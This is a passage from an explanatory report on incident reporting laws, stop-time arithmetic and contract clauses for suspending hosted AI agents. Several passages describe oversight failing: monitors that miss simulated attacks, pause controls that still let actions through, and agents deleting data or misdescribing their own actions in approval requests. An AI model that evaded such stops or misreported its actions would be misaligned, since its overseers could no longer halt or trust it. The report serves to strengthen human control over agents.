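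Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty does not depend on the postponed high-risk rules. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of whether this duty covers incidents during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the laboratories' incidents as the first test of the Act's enforcement. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk,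 2026).

Two US states have similar laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline for large developers from 1 January 2027.

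These laws target catastrophic risks, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. A run of wrong refunds would not qualify. The reports go to governments, and a customer whose agent uses one of these models has no right under these reporting rules to a warning or to help with its own incident.

### DORA: help at a price fixed beforehand

DORA regulates the relationship between customer and supplier much more directly. Under Article 30, a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident related to its service occurs, at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand. DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include a hosted AI agent, whether or not it is high-risk under the AI Act.

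The duty to assist applies when an incident is related to the service, so the firm does not first have to prove that the supplier caused it. Often nobody knows the cause in the first hours. A supplier that promised to help only with its own faults could spend those hours arguing that the customer had written bad instructions.

Agreeing on the price of urgent support in advance removes another source of delay. Alexey Grigorev had to upgrade his AWS support plan late at night to get a quick answer, and a bank employee in the same position might also need a manager's approval for the expense.

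DORA requires more of the contract when the service supports a critical or important function, such as making payments. The contract must set precise performance targets, including numerical ones, and require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect its service. The supplier must also test its contingency plans and support the firm through a transition period if the firm leaves. A bank could include a stop time in the performance targets, though DORA does not require one.

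DORA is therefore the closest legal model for supplier support, but it does not specify how quickly help must arrive or what it must include. A contract that promised "reasonable assistance" might comply and still be nearly useless for an incident on a Sunday night. Article 30 also makes the financial firm responsible for getting these terms from a supplier that may be far larger. A shop has no equivalent law to rely on, but it can ask for the same clause, and suppliers that sell to European banks should already have a version of it.

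As a last resort, regulators can make financial firms suspend their use of a service. They can do this only if the European supervisors have designated the supplier as critical and the supplier has not dealt with risks that the supervisors raised. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

The financial firm has reporting deadlines of its own for a major incident:

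| Report to the financial regulator | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification, even if nothing has changed |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |

If the firm recognises an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from then to report it. Some firms get extra time when a deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, but banks do not for the first two reports.

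An incident generally counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, costs above €100,000, effects in at least two EU countries, damage to the firm's reputation, and a harmful loss of data or confidentiality. A successful attack on a critical service that could lead to data loss can count as major without crossing a second threshold.

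### GDPR and NIS2

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to far more organisations. If an agent exposes personal data, Article 33 requires the customer to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The customer doesn't have to notify if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current text before writing a 72-hour deadline into a plan.

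A supplier that handles the data on the customer's behalf must tell the customer without undue delay after becoming aware of a breach, but there is no fixed limit in hours. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, the customer is normally considered aware once the supplier informs it, so a slow supplier does not automatically make its customer miss the deadline. But the delay leaves people unprotected for longer, as when Cloudflare heard about the Drift theft three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens.

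Article 28 of the GDPR also requires the contract to make such a supplier help the customer meet its security and breach-reporting duties. So the shop has some legal claim to help if its refund agent emails order histories to strangers, but not if the agent merely pays too many refunds. Unlike DORA, the GDPR does not settle who pays for the help.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month after that. Banks follow DORA's reporting rules instead, but a bank's supplier may have to report under NIS2 if it runs a cloud service.

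### A bank's agent sends data to the wrong people

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a supplier's hosted agent to answer questions about accounts and to email statements to customers. At 09:00 on a Monday, after the supplier updates it, the agent starts sending customers other people's statements, at a rate of 60 a minute.

| Monday | What happens | Which clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent sends the first wrong statement | None, because nobody knows yet |
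| 09:30 | The supplier's monitoring detects the error | The supplier must tell the bank without undue delay under the GDPR; its 24-hour and 72-hour NIS2 periods also start, if NIS2 applies and the incident is significant |
| 09:45 | The supplier phones the bank and confirms the breach | The bank's 24-hour limit under DORA and its 72 hours under the GDPR |
| 09:50 | The bank revokes the agent's access to email, and the sending stops | None |
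| 13:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | The bank's four hours under DORA |
| 16:30 | The bank sends its initial notification | The 72 hours for DORA's intermediate report |

By 09:50 the agent had sent 3,000 statements to the wrong people, 2,700 of them before the bank knew anything was wrong. No law in the table required the bank to act within five minutes, or the supplier to call within 15. If the supplier had sent an email that nobody opened until noon, the agent could have sent another 7,800 statements.

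The bank decides at 13:00 that the incident is major because it has affected an authorised banking service, exposed confidential data and will probably cost more than €100,000. If only 40 statements had been misdirected, the bank might have decided that the incident was not major. It would then not have had to report it under DORA, but it would still have had to consider the GDPR.

The bank's deadlines could also have started running earlier. If a customer had phoned at 09:10 to say that she had received a stranger's statement, the bank would have had to investigate promptly, without waiting for the supplier to confirm the problem.

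From here the bank depends on the supplier for most of the facts in its reports.

| Deadline | The bank's report | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | Initial notification under DORA | When the error began, whether the agent has stopped, and whether other financial firms or countries are affected |
| Thursday 09:45 | Breach notification under the GDPR | How many people and records are involved, what the statements contained, and who received them |
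| Thursday 16:30 | Intermediate report under DORA | Corrected numbers, progress on the cause, and the state of repairs |
| One month after the intermediate report | Final report under DORA | The root cause, the permanent fix, and figures for the cost |

The bank may send the GDPR information in stages, so it can meet Thursday's deadline even without a total. It must also tell the affected customers without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk, which seems likely when strangers have their account details. DORA separately requires the bank to warn clients when a major incident affects their financial interests. The bank needs a list matching each statement to its recipient before it can write to the right 3,000 people, so the list is more urgent than an explanation of the cause. The list may exist only in the supplier's logs.

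The AI Act adds no deadlines for the bank in 2026. An agent that answers account questions is not normally high-risk, and even if this one also assessed loan applications, the bank's duties under Article 26 would not yet apply. The US laws do not apply to the bank either, because they bind model developers.

None of the deadlines requires the supplier to produce the list by a set time. Under DORA and the GDPR, the contract must require the supplier to help, but if it sets no time limit and the supplier takes two days to export its logs, the bank would receive the list on Wednesday morning. The bank would then have less than a day to check 3,000 entries before its GDPR deadline, and for two days it would have been unable to warn the customers whose statements had gone to strangers.

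## How to set a stop time: a worked calculation

The laws don't set a stop time in minutes, so a customer has to work out its own from the loss it can bear. The estimate below uses simple arithmetic and is not a published standard.

Suppose an agent takes r harmful actions a minute, and each costs the customer c after it has recovered what it can. When the agent stops, q in-flight actions still go through. If T is the number of minutes from the first harmful action to the confirmed stop, then:

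loss ≈ c × (r × T + q)

T has three parts: detection (from the first harmful action to the alert), decision (from the alert to the stop order) and the stop time itself. If L is the largest loss the customer will tolerate, it can afford L/c harmful actions. The longest acceptable stop time is therefore:

(L/c − q) / r − detection time − decision time

### Three agents

The figures for these two agents are invented.

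| | Refund agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions a minute (r) | 2 | 30 |
| Cost of each (c) | £50 | £200 |
| Tolerable loss (L) | £5,000 | £60,000 |
| In-flight actions (q) | 4 | 0 |
| Minutes until the loss reaches L | 48 | 10 |
| Detection and decision | 20 + 10 minutes | 5 + 5 minutes |
| Time left for the stop | 18 minutes | None |

The refund agent's owner can afford 100 wrong refunds. Four are already in flight, and at two a minute the other 96 would take 48 minutes. People take 30 minutes to give the order to stop the agent, which leaves 18 minutes to carry it out. That is enough for a customer that can cancel a key itself, but probably too short for one that has to open a support ticket, since a 15-minute wait for a first response would use most of it. An access token that stays valid for an hour would outlast the full 48 minutes.

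The payment agent's owner gets an alert sooner and has staff who respond faster, but still loses £60,000 before anyone orders a stop. Even an instant switch would leave no margin, so this agent needs automatic limits.

The third agent can delete the only copy of a database worth £500,000 to a company that can tolerate a loss of £50,000. L/c is therefore 0.1, so even one deletion would exceed the tolerable loss. L/c should always be rounded down to a whole number, and if the result is zero, no stop time is short enough. The company has to take away the agent's power to delete, delay its deletions or keep a copy the agent cannot reach.

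### Buying time with limits and faster alerts

If the payment agent were capped at ten payments a minute, its owner would have 30 minutes before the loss reached £60,000, leaving 20 minutes for the stop. The cap would also hold back correct payments, so a business that normally makes 25 a minute could not use it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a specification from an industry body, lists limits on the impact of each action and on cumulative impact, alongside the cap on rate. The first reduces c. The second, like the hourly refund limit suggested earlier, can hold the loss below L even if nobody notices the fault. If the business never pays out more than £40,000 an hour, it could set the limit at £60,000. The limit should apply to the previous 60 minutes, not the clock hour. Otherwise, a fault that began at 13:55 could cause £30,000 in refunds before the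 count reset at 14:00, and another £60,000 afterwards.

Some rate limits also allow short bursts. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control*, a specification for controlling agents, includes a "token bucket" with a burst capacity and a refill rate. An agent can take a burst of actions at once, and after that it can act only as fast as the refill rate allows. In the formula, the burst counts as extra in-flight actions. With a burst of 60 payments and a refill rate of ten a minute, the payment agent's owner would have 14 minutes for the stop instead of 20.

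Saving a minute on either detection or the switch reduces the loss by the same amount, £100 for the refund agent and £6,000 for the payment agent. But there is often more time to save on detection. If the refund agent's owner already has a two-minute switch, the expected loss is £3,400. Replacing that switch with a one-second switch would save about £200, while an alert that halved the detection time would save £1,000.

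### Stopping on an uncertain alarm

Stopping an agent that was working properly also has a downside. Lawmakers have seldom considered this, but Perez points to California's SB 1047 as an exception. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm the agent would do while staff checked, and W the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping before checking is cheaper on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, or:

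p > W / (W + H)

If checking takes ten minutes, the refund agent could do £1,000 of harm in that time. If an unnecessary stop costs £200 in staff time and delayed replies, the owner should stop the agent before checking whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 17%. If staff can check in one minute, the possible harm falls to £100 and the threshold rises to about 67%, so the owner should usually have them check first.

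Suppose one alert in 20 has turned out to be real. Stopping the agent every time would cost £3,800 in false alarms for every £1,000 of harm prevented. Lowering its automatic refund limit to zero might cost £20 per false alarm, or £380 for the same benefit. This supports the sequence that former FDIC official Sultan Meghji recommended to American Banker: slow the agent down, constrain it, bring in a person, and only then stop it.

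The rule uses averages, so a company that could not survive the loss should stop at a lower probability. The rule also needs a fallback for when a safety check returns no result. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), which presents a prototype system for checking agents' actions, proposes that if a check runs out of time, the system should block high-risk actions and open a priority case for review. Lower-risk actions may go ahead, but only with logging and escalation. A payment agent's owner could therefore hold large payments and let small ones through on those conditions.

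### Where the estimate can fail

The rate may not be constant. Meghji warned that an agent could take a bad action and then "a thousand more in 20 seconds". At £50 each, those thousand would cost £50,000 before most people had read the alert. An average can also hide a faster rate, as it probably did at Knight Capital. The customer should therefore use the highest rate its systems allow rather than the rate it expects. If the refund agent could issue 20 refunds a minute, it could make all 96 of the mistakes the customer can afford in less than five minutes.

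In-flight actions are also easy to undercount. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls in software frameworks for building agents. In five of them, pausing the agent for a person's approval held back one branch of the work, but another action in the same step could still go through. If 30 payments got through this way, the payment agent's owner would lose another £6,000.

The cost of an action can be hard to know, and some actions keep causing harm after the agent has stopped. If an agent changes a supplier's bank details once, employees might pay the wrong account for weeks. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises a Berkeley risk-management guide for treating agents' work as separate actions that people can review. In practice, agents carry out plans that run across several tools and sub-agents. The formula also treats actions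 as separate, so a customer should give a high c to any action that other people or systems will rely on.

Errors may not be independent either. If one supplier update affects three agents, their losses add up, and L has to cover all three. A monitor can also miss the same attack repeatedly. In the Anthropic test that Axios described, half of the simulated attacks escaped detection in all ten trials. If each trial had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in 1,000 would have escaped all ten. Running the same monitor more often would therefore help little, and the customer needs a different kind of check.

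This calculation is least useful for harm that builds slowly. Meghji described a "quiet disaster" in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody is measuring them. Suppose an agent handles 20,000 refunds a day and underpays 1,000 of them by £2 each. If the owner has to make up the difference, it owes £2,000 a day, or £180,000 after 90 days. A minute's delay in stopping the agent adds less than £2, so the speed of the switch hardly matters. To keep the loss under £5,000, the owner has to find the error within two and a half days.

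One refund in 20 is wrong, so an employee who checks 60 random refunds a day against the original orders has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

### Published targets

Few organisations have published a time for stopping an agent, and the figures that exist measure different things.

| Time | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Ending an agent by hand | Cloud Security Alliance |
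| 5 seconds | Raising an alert about algorithmic trading | EU trading rules |
| 30 minutes | Confirming that a severe alert is false before a pause is due | OpenAI's internal rule |
| 1 hour | Disabling the account of a high-risk person | FedRAMP value listed by Cloudaware |
| 96 hours | Revoking a licence to use an AI system | California's AI Transparency Act |

The one-second target is the only one here for an agent kill switch. The framework does not specify whether that second includes cancelling credentials or confirming that nothing is still running. A program that checks its off switch once a minute, a default that TianPan.co describes, could not meet the target. One second is far stricter than necessary for the refund agent, but too late for the payment agent.

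The Cloud Security Alliance makes a better argument for automatic controls in *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, its summary of a security conference. It cites an attack in which the intruder took 27 seconds to move into other systems, which is too little time for a person to investigate an alert and choose a response.

US government security controls let each organisation set its own time limit. One control in the NIST catalogue, reproduced in *Access Control (AC)* by FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires an organisation to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a period it chooses. Cloudaware's *AC-2(13) Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals (M)(H)* gives a FedRAMP limit of one hour, but FedRAMP's 2026 page assigns no value for this control. Either way, the control covers people's accounts rather than agents'.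 For a related control on cutting off remote access, the guidance in myctrl.tools' *AC-17(9) Disconnect Or Disable Access* says the speed should depend on how critical the work is. NIST has proposed versions of its controls for single agents and groups of agents, which could eventually include stop times.

Laws are no more precise. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four require stopping a service or someone's use of it. California's 96-hour limit, for example, applies when a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

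Perez also describes an internal Microsoft standard that requires developers to record how long it takes to turn a feature off everywhere it runs. The standard sets no maximum time, but a customer could ask its supplier for the same measurement.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, proposes measuring "time-to-contain", the time from the start of an incident until an automatic switch or a person contains it. This is close to T in the formula. The review recommends measuring it in drills and reporting the slowest results as well as the median, but sets no target.

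### Proposed times by class of agent

For setting a stop time, it is more useful to sort agents by how fast they can do harm and how much of that harm the customer can reverse than by how independently they act. The Cloud Security Alliance sorts them by independence and puts limited refund processing in the same class as reordering stock, although mistakes in the two jobs may differ greatly in what they cost and how quickly they do harm.

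The times below are a proposal based on the three worked examples. No regulator or standards body has adopted them.

| Class of agent | Stop time | Alert-to-stop time | What the customer needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only drafts work that staff check | 1 hour | 4 hours | Staff who do check it |
| Acts slowly, with small losses per action, such as the refund agent | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | A cap on the hourly total |
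| Acts quickly or moves large sums, such as the payment agent | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | Automatic caps on rate and total |
| Can exceed the tolerable loss in one action | 5 minutes | 5 minutes, with an automatic stop order | Approval or a delay for that action, and a backup the agent cannot reach |

With a 15-minute stop, the refund agent would cost its owner £4,700, just inside the £5,000 limit. The payment agent would cost £30,000 with a cap of ten payments a minute, but £90,000 without one. In the last class, a five-minute stop only limits what else the agent does, because the first harmful action may already have caused the main loss.

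A customer whose own calculation gives a shorter time should use that time instead. It should also compare the limit with its slowest drill, not its average. If three drills take six minutes each and a fourth, on a Sunday night, takes 25, the refund agent's owner has not met its 18-minute limit. Four results are too few to dismiss the slow drill as a rare exception, and at one drill a quarter, the owner would need five years to collect 20.

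## Contract clauses: the right to suspend and the supplier's duties during an incident

A customer that has worked out a stop time still needs its supplier to agree to it in writing, and standard contracts rarely help. According to Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), most agents still come with ordinary terms for software as a service (SaaS), software that the supplier hosts and customers use over the internet. These terms usually promise only that the service will be available, so a supplier can meet them even if its refund agent pays the wrong people all weekend, as long as the agent doesn't crash.

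Law firms have begun to propose better terms, and public bodies in Australia, the EU and the US have drafted model clauses. Most include some way to stop or suspend an agent but leave the response time to the parties.

### What law firms propose

Bristows says customers may need a clear right to suspend or disable an agent quickly. The contract should also say how fast the suspension must take effect and what support the supplier must provide during an incident. The firm does not suggest a time or describe the support.

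Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes a "kill-switch" right that lets the customer suspend an agent immediately if it behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, "even if the vendor disagrees". Without those last words, a supplier could keep the agent running while it argued that nothing was wrong. The firm also describes contracts that make the supplier pause or retrain a model whose results have drifted, even if the service is technically available.

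Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that older contracts, written for software under close human control, may not give a customer the right to suspend or override an agent in real time, see its logs, or make the supplier cooperate with an investigation and fix the problem. Many also exclude liability for the losses an agent is most likely to cause, such as lost data and lost profits.

Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) proposes a different type of contract. It compares an agent that does a whole job to an outsourced team and borrows terms from outsourcing. Under these terms, the supplier promises to carry out defined tasks, and the contract sets out what the agent may do alone and when it must ask a person. Performance targets measure results, such as processing 99% of invoices correctly. Faegre Drinker similarly suggests that the supplier run the agent and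 sell the finished work.

Outsourcing terms give the customer a better claim after a mistake but do not stop the agent, so the customer also needs a right to suspend it. An agent that handles 20,000 refunds a month could pay 200 of them wrongly in one night and still meet a monthly accuracy target of 99%.

The firms also differ on who decides to suspend an agent. Morgan Lewis describes a right that the customer can use alone. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers contracts with integrators, the companies that build agents into a customer's systems. It treats major technical changes as a joint process, which should identify who can suspend the agent, reduce its authority, require more human review or go back to an earlier version. A joint committee is a reasonable way to choose a new model, but in an emergency one person at the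 customer has to be able to stop the agent without waiting for approval and explain the decision afterwards.

### What the public model clauses require

| | Australia | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Government contract template, version 1 | Non-binding clauses for high-risk AI, February 2025 | Draft clause, revised in June 2026 |
| Means of stopping | A circuit breaker that works on the buyer's instruction and through a tool the buyer can use | A "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state | The government may suspend its use of the system |
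| Speed | "Immediately" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Incident notice to the buyer | Immediately, even on suspicion | No deadline | Within 72 hours, then daily updates (March draft) |

Australia's clause is the strongest. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, the seller must also stop the system as soon as it learns of an AI incident or hazard. The buyer pays nothing for any period when a security incident prevents it from using the service.

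The circuit-breaker wording is close to a sample clause in the Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023). The society published two versions of the clause. The circuit breaker must work immediately on the customer's instructions in the version that favours customers, while the supplier decides when to use it and owes no refund in the version that favours suppliers.

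The Australian clause does not require the seller to confirm the stop, test the circuit breaker or get the buyer's approval before restarting. The seller's duty to stop the system for any hazard could also cause unnecessary shutdowns. If an agent that answers questions about benefits gave one wrong address, the agency might prefer to correct the address and keep the agent running. The template tells buyers to adapt its clauses, so an agency could require the seller to phone before stopping the system when nobody is in immediate danger.

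Australia had already published separate model clauses on 17 March 2025, according to AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025). The law firm JWS (2025) objected that those clauses overlooked the buyer's role, since the buyer often supplies the data and its source systems. The contract template partly meets this objection, because some of the seller's duties do not apply to the extent that the buyer caused the breach.

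The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) repeat the AI Act's requirement for a stop button. They also require the supplier to correct a system immediately if it does not meet the clauses, normally at no extra charge. But they give the buyer no right to order a suspension, and the duty to correct does not cover a system that meets the clauses and still does harm. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* describes a lighter set for AI that is not high-risk. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, which discusses an earlier draft, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the lighter set.

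The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), lets the government suspend use of an AI system until the contractor has dealt with performance problems. The draft does not require the contractor to halt the system, so an agent may keep working through a queue on the contractor's servers after the government stops using it.

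Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, report that the June version keeps the right to suspend but covers only large language models. It also broadens the March draft's duty to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes. For emergency changes, the contractor must give notice immediately and describe how it could reverse them. This notice would help a customer work out whether an update caused an incident. The clause is not yet in force. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August and left open how the agency would proceed.

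### The parts of a suspension right

A contract should list who may order a stop by role, such as the head of support and the duty manager on each shift, because named employees may leave. The supplier should have to obey anyone on the list without asking for someone more senior. It still has to check who is calling, for example with a code or by phoning back a registered number. The customer can also authorise the supplier to suspend payments without an order if harm is continuing and nobody on the list answers within five minutes.

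The contract should let the customer stop the agent for any reason. Morgan Lewis's narrower wording covers most incidents, but a supplier could still dispute whether an agent's behaviour was unpredictable. Customers have little incentive to abuse the broader right, because a needless stop mainly hurts them by leaving their shoppers waiting. The parties can argue about the cause later, when they settle the fees and the cost of repairs.

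Australia's template rightly provides two channels, because an outage could also take down the dashboard. The second channel should be a phone line to someone who can operate the switch, not a general support queue. The contract should also forbid the supplier from removing or altering the customer's control unless it gives notice and provides a working replacement.

The contract can define the scope of a suspension order using the four levels of authority in Vorys' *Agentic AI*: an agent may carry out a task alone, only recommend it, carry it out after a person approves, or not do it at all. During an incident, a customer could require a person to approve refunds that the agent previously issued alone. The order should also cover any sub-agents and scheduled jobs that perform the suspended task.

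The contract should set a time limit in minutes for stopping the agent, based on the customer's calculation of the loss it can bear. If the clause only says "immediately", a supplier that took 20 minutes could say that it had started immediately. The time should run from when the customer uses the control or its call connects until the supplier confirms that the agent has stopped.

The contract also needs a consequence for missing the deadline. Service credits, which are discounts for poor service, are usually too small. On a fee of $1,000 a month, a 10% credit is worth $100, and an agent paying $240 a minute in wrong refunds would lose that in 25 seconds. The right to claim the money lost after the deadline, and to end the contract after a second failure, would be more useful.

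When the supplier confirms that the agent has stopped, it should state what it checked, including the process, the queue, the sub-agents and the keys, and list the actions that were in progress when the order arrived. If the supplier cannot confirm the stop by the deadline, the contract should require it to say so immediately, so that the customer can revoke more keys.

Australia's rule and the society's supplier version differ widely on fees. A workable compromise is that fees for the suspended tasks stop when the customer orders the suspension, but become payable later if the investigation finds that the customer's settings caused the problem or that the agent was working properly.

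Only the customer should be able to approve a restart. The test before a restart could use the "shadow mode" that Morgan Lewis describes, in which the agent works in parallel without affecting real decisions. The refund agent might process 300 real cases while employees decide the refunds. If it still got one case in 100 wrong, the trial would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

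Going back to an earlier version may be quicker. The society's customer version requires the supplier to keep a set number of earlier versions and a log of the main differences. Its drafting notes warn that this costs money and may be impossible if the supplier no longer maintains the system. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* recommends a duty on the supplier to reverse any update it released without the approval the contract requires.

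The parties should test the kill switch before the agent goes live. Lander & Rogers proposes acceptance tests in which the agent must refuse dangerous commands, such as deleting data without a person's approval. These tests could also include a timed stop. Once the agent is live, two drills a year would be a reasonable minimum, with at least one outside office hours.

### What the supplier should do during the incident

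A customer outside finance can copy DORA's duty to assist into its contract, but the contract should list the tasks that the duty covers. The supplier's most important task is to keep someone who can stop the agent available at any hour. That person should also tell the customer which accounts and keys the agent has been using, because the customer may have to disable some of them itself.

The supplier may first learn of a fault from another customer. If an update makes the agent misread return dates, a report from the first shop to notice could save the others a lot of money. The contract should require the supplier to warn every affected customer within, say, an hour of finding that the fault may have spread. The warning can leave out the first shop's name and need not admit liability. Without this duty, customers may find out from the news, as Elastic did in the Drift breach.

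The supplier should also preserve its records from the first alert. GSA's March draft requires suppliers to preserve them for at least 90 days in security incidents involving government data. The European Commission's clauses require the supplier to keep the logs under its control for the whole contract and then hand them over. That is safer for a shop, whose accountants might not discover the wrong refunds until the end of the year.

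Mayer Brown lists the agent's instructions, the tools it used, its decisions and the model version among the useful records. The contract should specify their format and how the customer will get them. Bristows adds that the records may be spread across several companies, so the supplier should have to collect them.

Privacy terms can limit what logs record about an incident. GSA's June draft requires logs that track what happens to government data without recording the data itself. Such a log might show that an agent paid an invoice but not what the invoice contained. A customer with similar terms would need its own copy of what the agent read.

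Finally, the stop order has to reach the supplier's subcontractors. The June draft would extend GSA's requirements to the companies that develop, operate, integrate and provide the model, either through contract terms or through signed statements that they comply. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That is a good objection to many of GSA's requirements, but if another company is running the model, that company can carry out a stop order without the developer's help.

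Lander & Rogers doubts that small developers can persuade large AI providers to accept their customers' terms. A small supplier can still promise to stop its own agent, because it can halt the process and cut the agent's connection to the model without asking the model provider. It should have to pass on a stop order only when another company controls something needed to stop the agent, such as the servers it runs on.

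### What the supplier should do afterwards

The shop needs a list of the affected refunds before it needs a full explanation, so the contract should set separate deadlines. The supplier could deliver the list within 24 hours and a report on the cause within ten working days. The report should cover when the fault began, what caused it, why nobody detected it sooner and what the supplier has changed.

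Suppliers will sometimes blame the customer. In its advice on integrators, Mayer Brown says that a company claiming relief because its customer failed to do something should have to report the failure promptly and limit its effects where it reasonably can. The company should also keep doing the unaffected work and verify through analysis that the failure was the cause. An AI supplier should have to meet the same standard before it charges for repairs.

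How a supplier helps reverse an agent's actions depends on the agent. If the agent issued mistaken refunds, the supplier might match each payment to its order and draft messages asking shoppers to return the money. The supplier cannot promise to recover it, because some shoppers will refuse. If the agent damaged a database, the supplier might restore a backup or press the hosting company to do so.

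The customer may also have to report to a regulator. Clifford Chance considers it essential that the contract at least lets the customer meet its regulatory obligations. A supplier's promise to provide information "within 72 hours" would not help a customer whose own report is due at the same time. A customer with a 72-hour reporting deadline should ask for the first facts within 24 hours and corrections as they become available.

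The supplier should fix the cause before the agent restarts. Morgan Lewis describes "retraining windows", which are deadlines for updating or retraining a model after a serious problem, and notes that a simple patch may not be enough. If the supplier misses the deadline, the customer should be able to end the contract and recover any prepaid fees.

### When the customer's own settings caused the problem

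Suppose an employee at the shop types a return window of 300 days instead of 30, and the agent follows that instruction and pays 400 late refunds. Mayer Brown would let the supplier exclude such cases from its promise to cover third-party claims. The firm suggests the same exception for faulty data from the customer and for actions that the customer's staff approved. Its general principle is that whoever controls a decision should bear more of the risk.

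That principle is a fair way to decide who pays, but the supplier should help first, whatever the cause. In this example, its engineers might spend six hours matching refunds to orders. The shop would owe $1,200 at an agreed rate of $200 an hour. If the cause were still unclear when the work ended, the supplier could wait for the report before sending an invoice.

The exception for approved actions should shift the cost to the customer only if the agent's request accurately described what it was about to do. For example, an employee might approve a request to "remove duplicate records" without knowing that the agent had selected the only copies.

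Vorys's sample wording divides responsibility another way, making the supplier pay for unauthorised actions that result from a breach of its commitments or a failure of the safeguards it controls. Vorys also suggests a promise to set up the service so that the agent cannot "knowingly" exceed its authority. The customer should delete "knowingly", because it would invite a long dispute over what the agent knew.

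### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers run many customers' agents on shared systems, so they may fear that one customer's suspension order will interrupt service for others. The right to suspend should therefore cover only the customer's own agents, accounts and tasks. If a supplier cannot stop one customer's agent without stopping everyone's, the customer should know that before signing.

A nervous customer might also stop an agent that is working properly and then complain about the backlog. The contract can suspend the supplier's performance targets while the agent is off and require the customer to pay the fees if there was no fault. The supplier could charge for restarts after an agreed number of needless stops, but the charge should be low enough that a night manager does not hesitate to stop the agent.

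The supplier may not control the customer's tools. Mayer Brown reports that integrators resist guaranteeing products made by other companies, and an agent supplier could likewise object to guaranteeing a shop's Stripe account. The supplier can reasonably limit its promise to the parts it runs. In return, it should keep an up-to-date list of the outside accounts its agent can reach, so the customer knows what else to close. Lander & Rogers expects suppliers to accept this sort of arrangement. It considers them unlikely to take on liability for everything an agent does, but says they may accept it for specific duties such as monitoring, testing and keeping backups.

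The hardest objection is that a supplier charging $12,000 a year cannot insure a customer against every mistake its agent might make, and Mayer Brown says neither side can model the risk well. But the loss from a late stop is much easier to estimate. If the agent pays $240 a minute in wrong refunds and the supplier stops it 45 minutes after the deadline, the delay has cost $10,800. The contract could set a separate, higher limit for this loss, which lawyers call a "super cap", at five times the annual fee, or $60,000. At the same rate, that would cover a delay of just over four hours.

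GSA has made a similar concession to contractors, but it covers the cost of removing a system after termination. Under its June draft, contractors would be liable for that cost only if they had received written notice and failed to fix the problem, and their liability would be limited to a percentage of the contract's value. GSA left the percentage blank.

### A sample clause

This illustration is for the refund agent with a 15-minute stop time. It is not legal advice, and a lawyer should adapt it to the contract and the applicable law.

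1. The Customer may suspend the Agent, or any of its tasks, at any time and for any reason. Anyone on the Customer's stop list may give the order through the stop control or the incident phone line.
2. Within 15 minutes of the order, the Supplier shall stop the suspended tasks, including related sub-agents and scheduled jobs, and confirm in writing that they can take no further action. If it cannot confirm this in time, it shall immediately tell the Customer which accounts and keys to disable.
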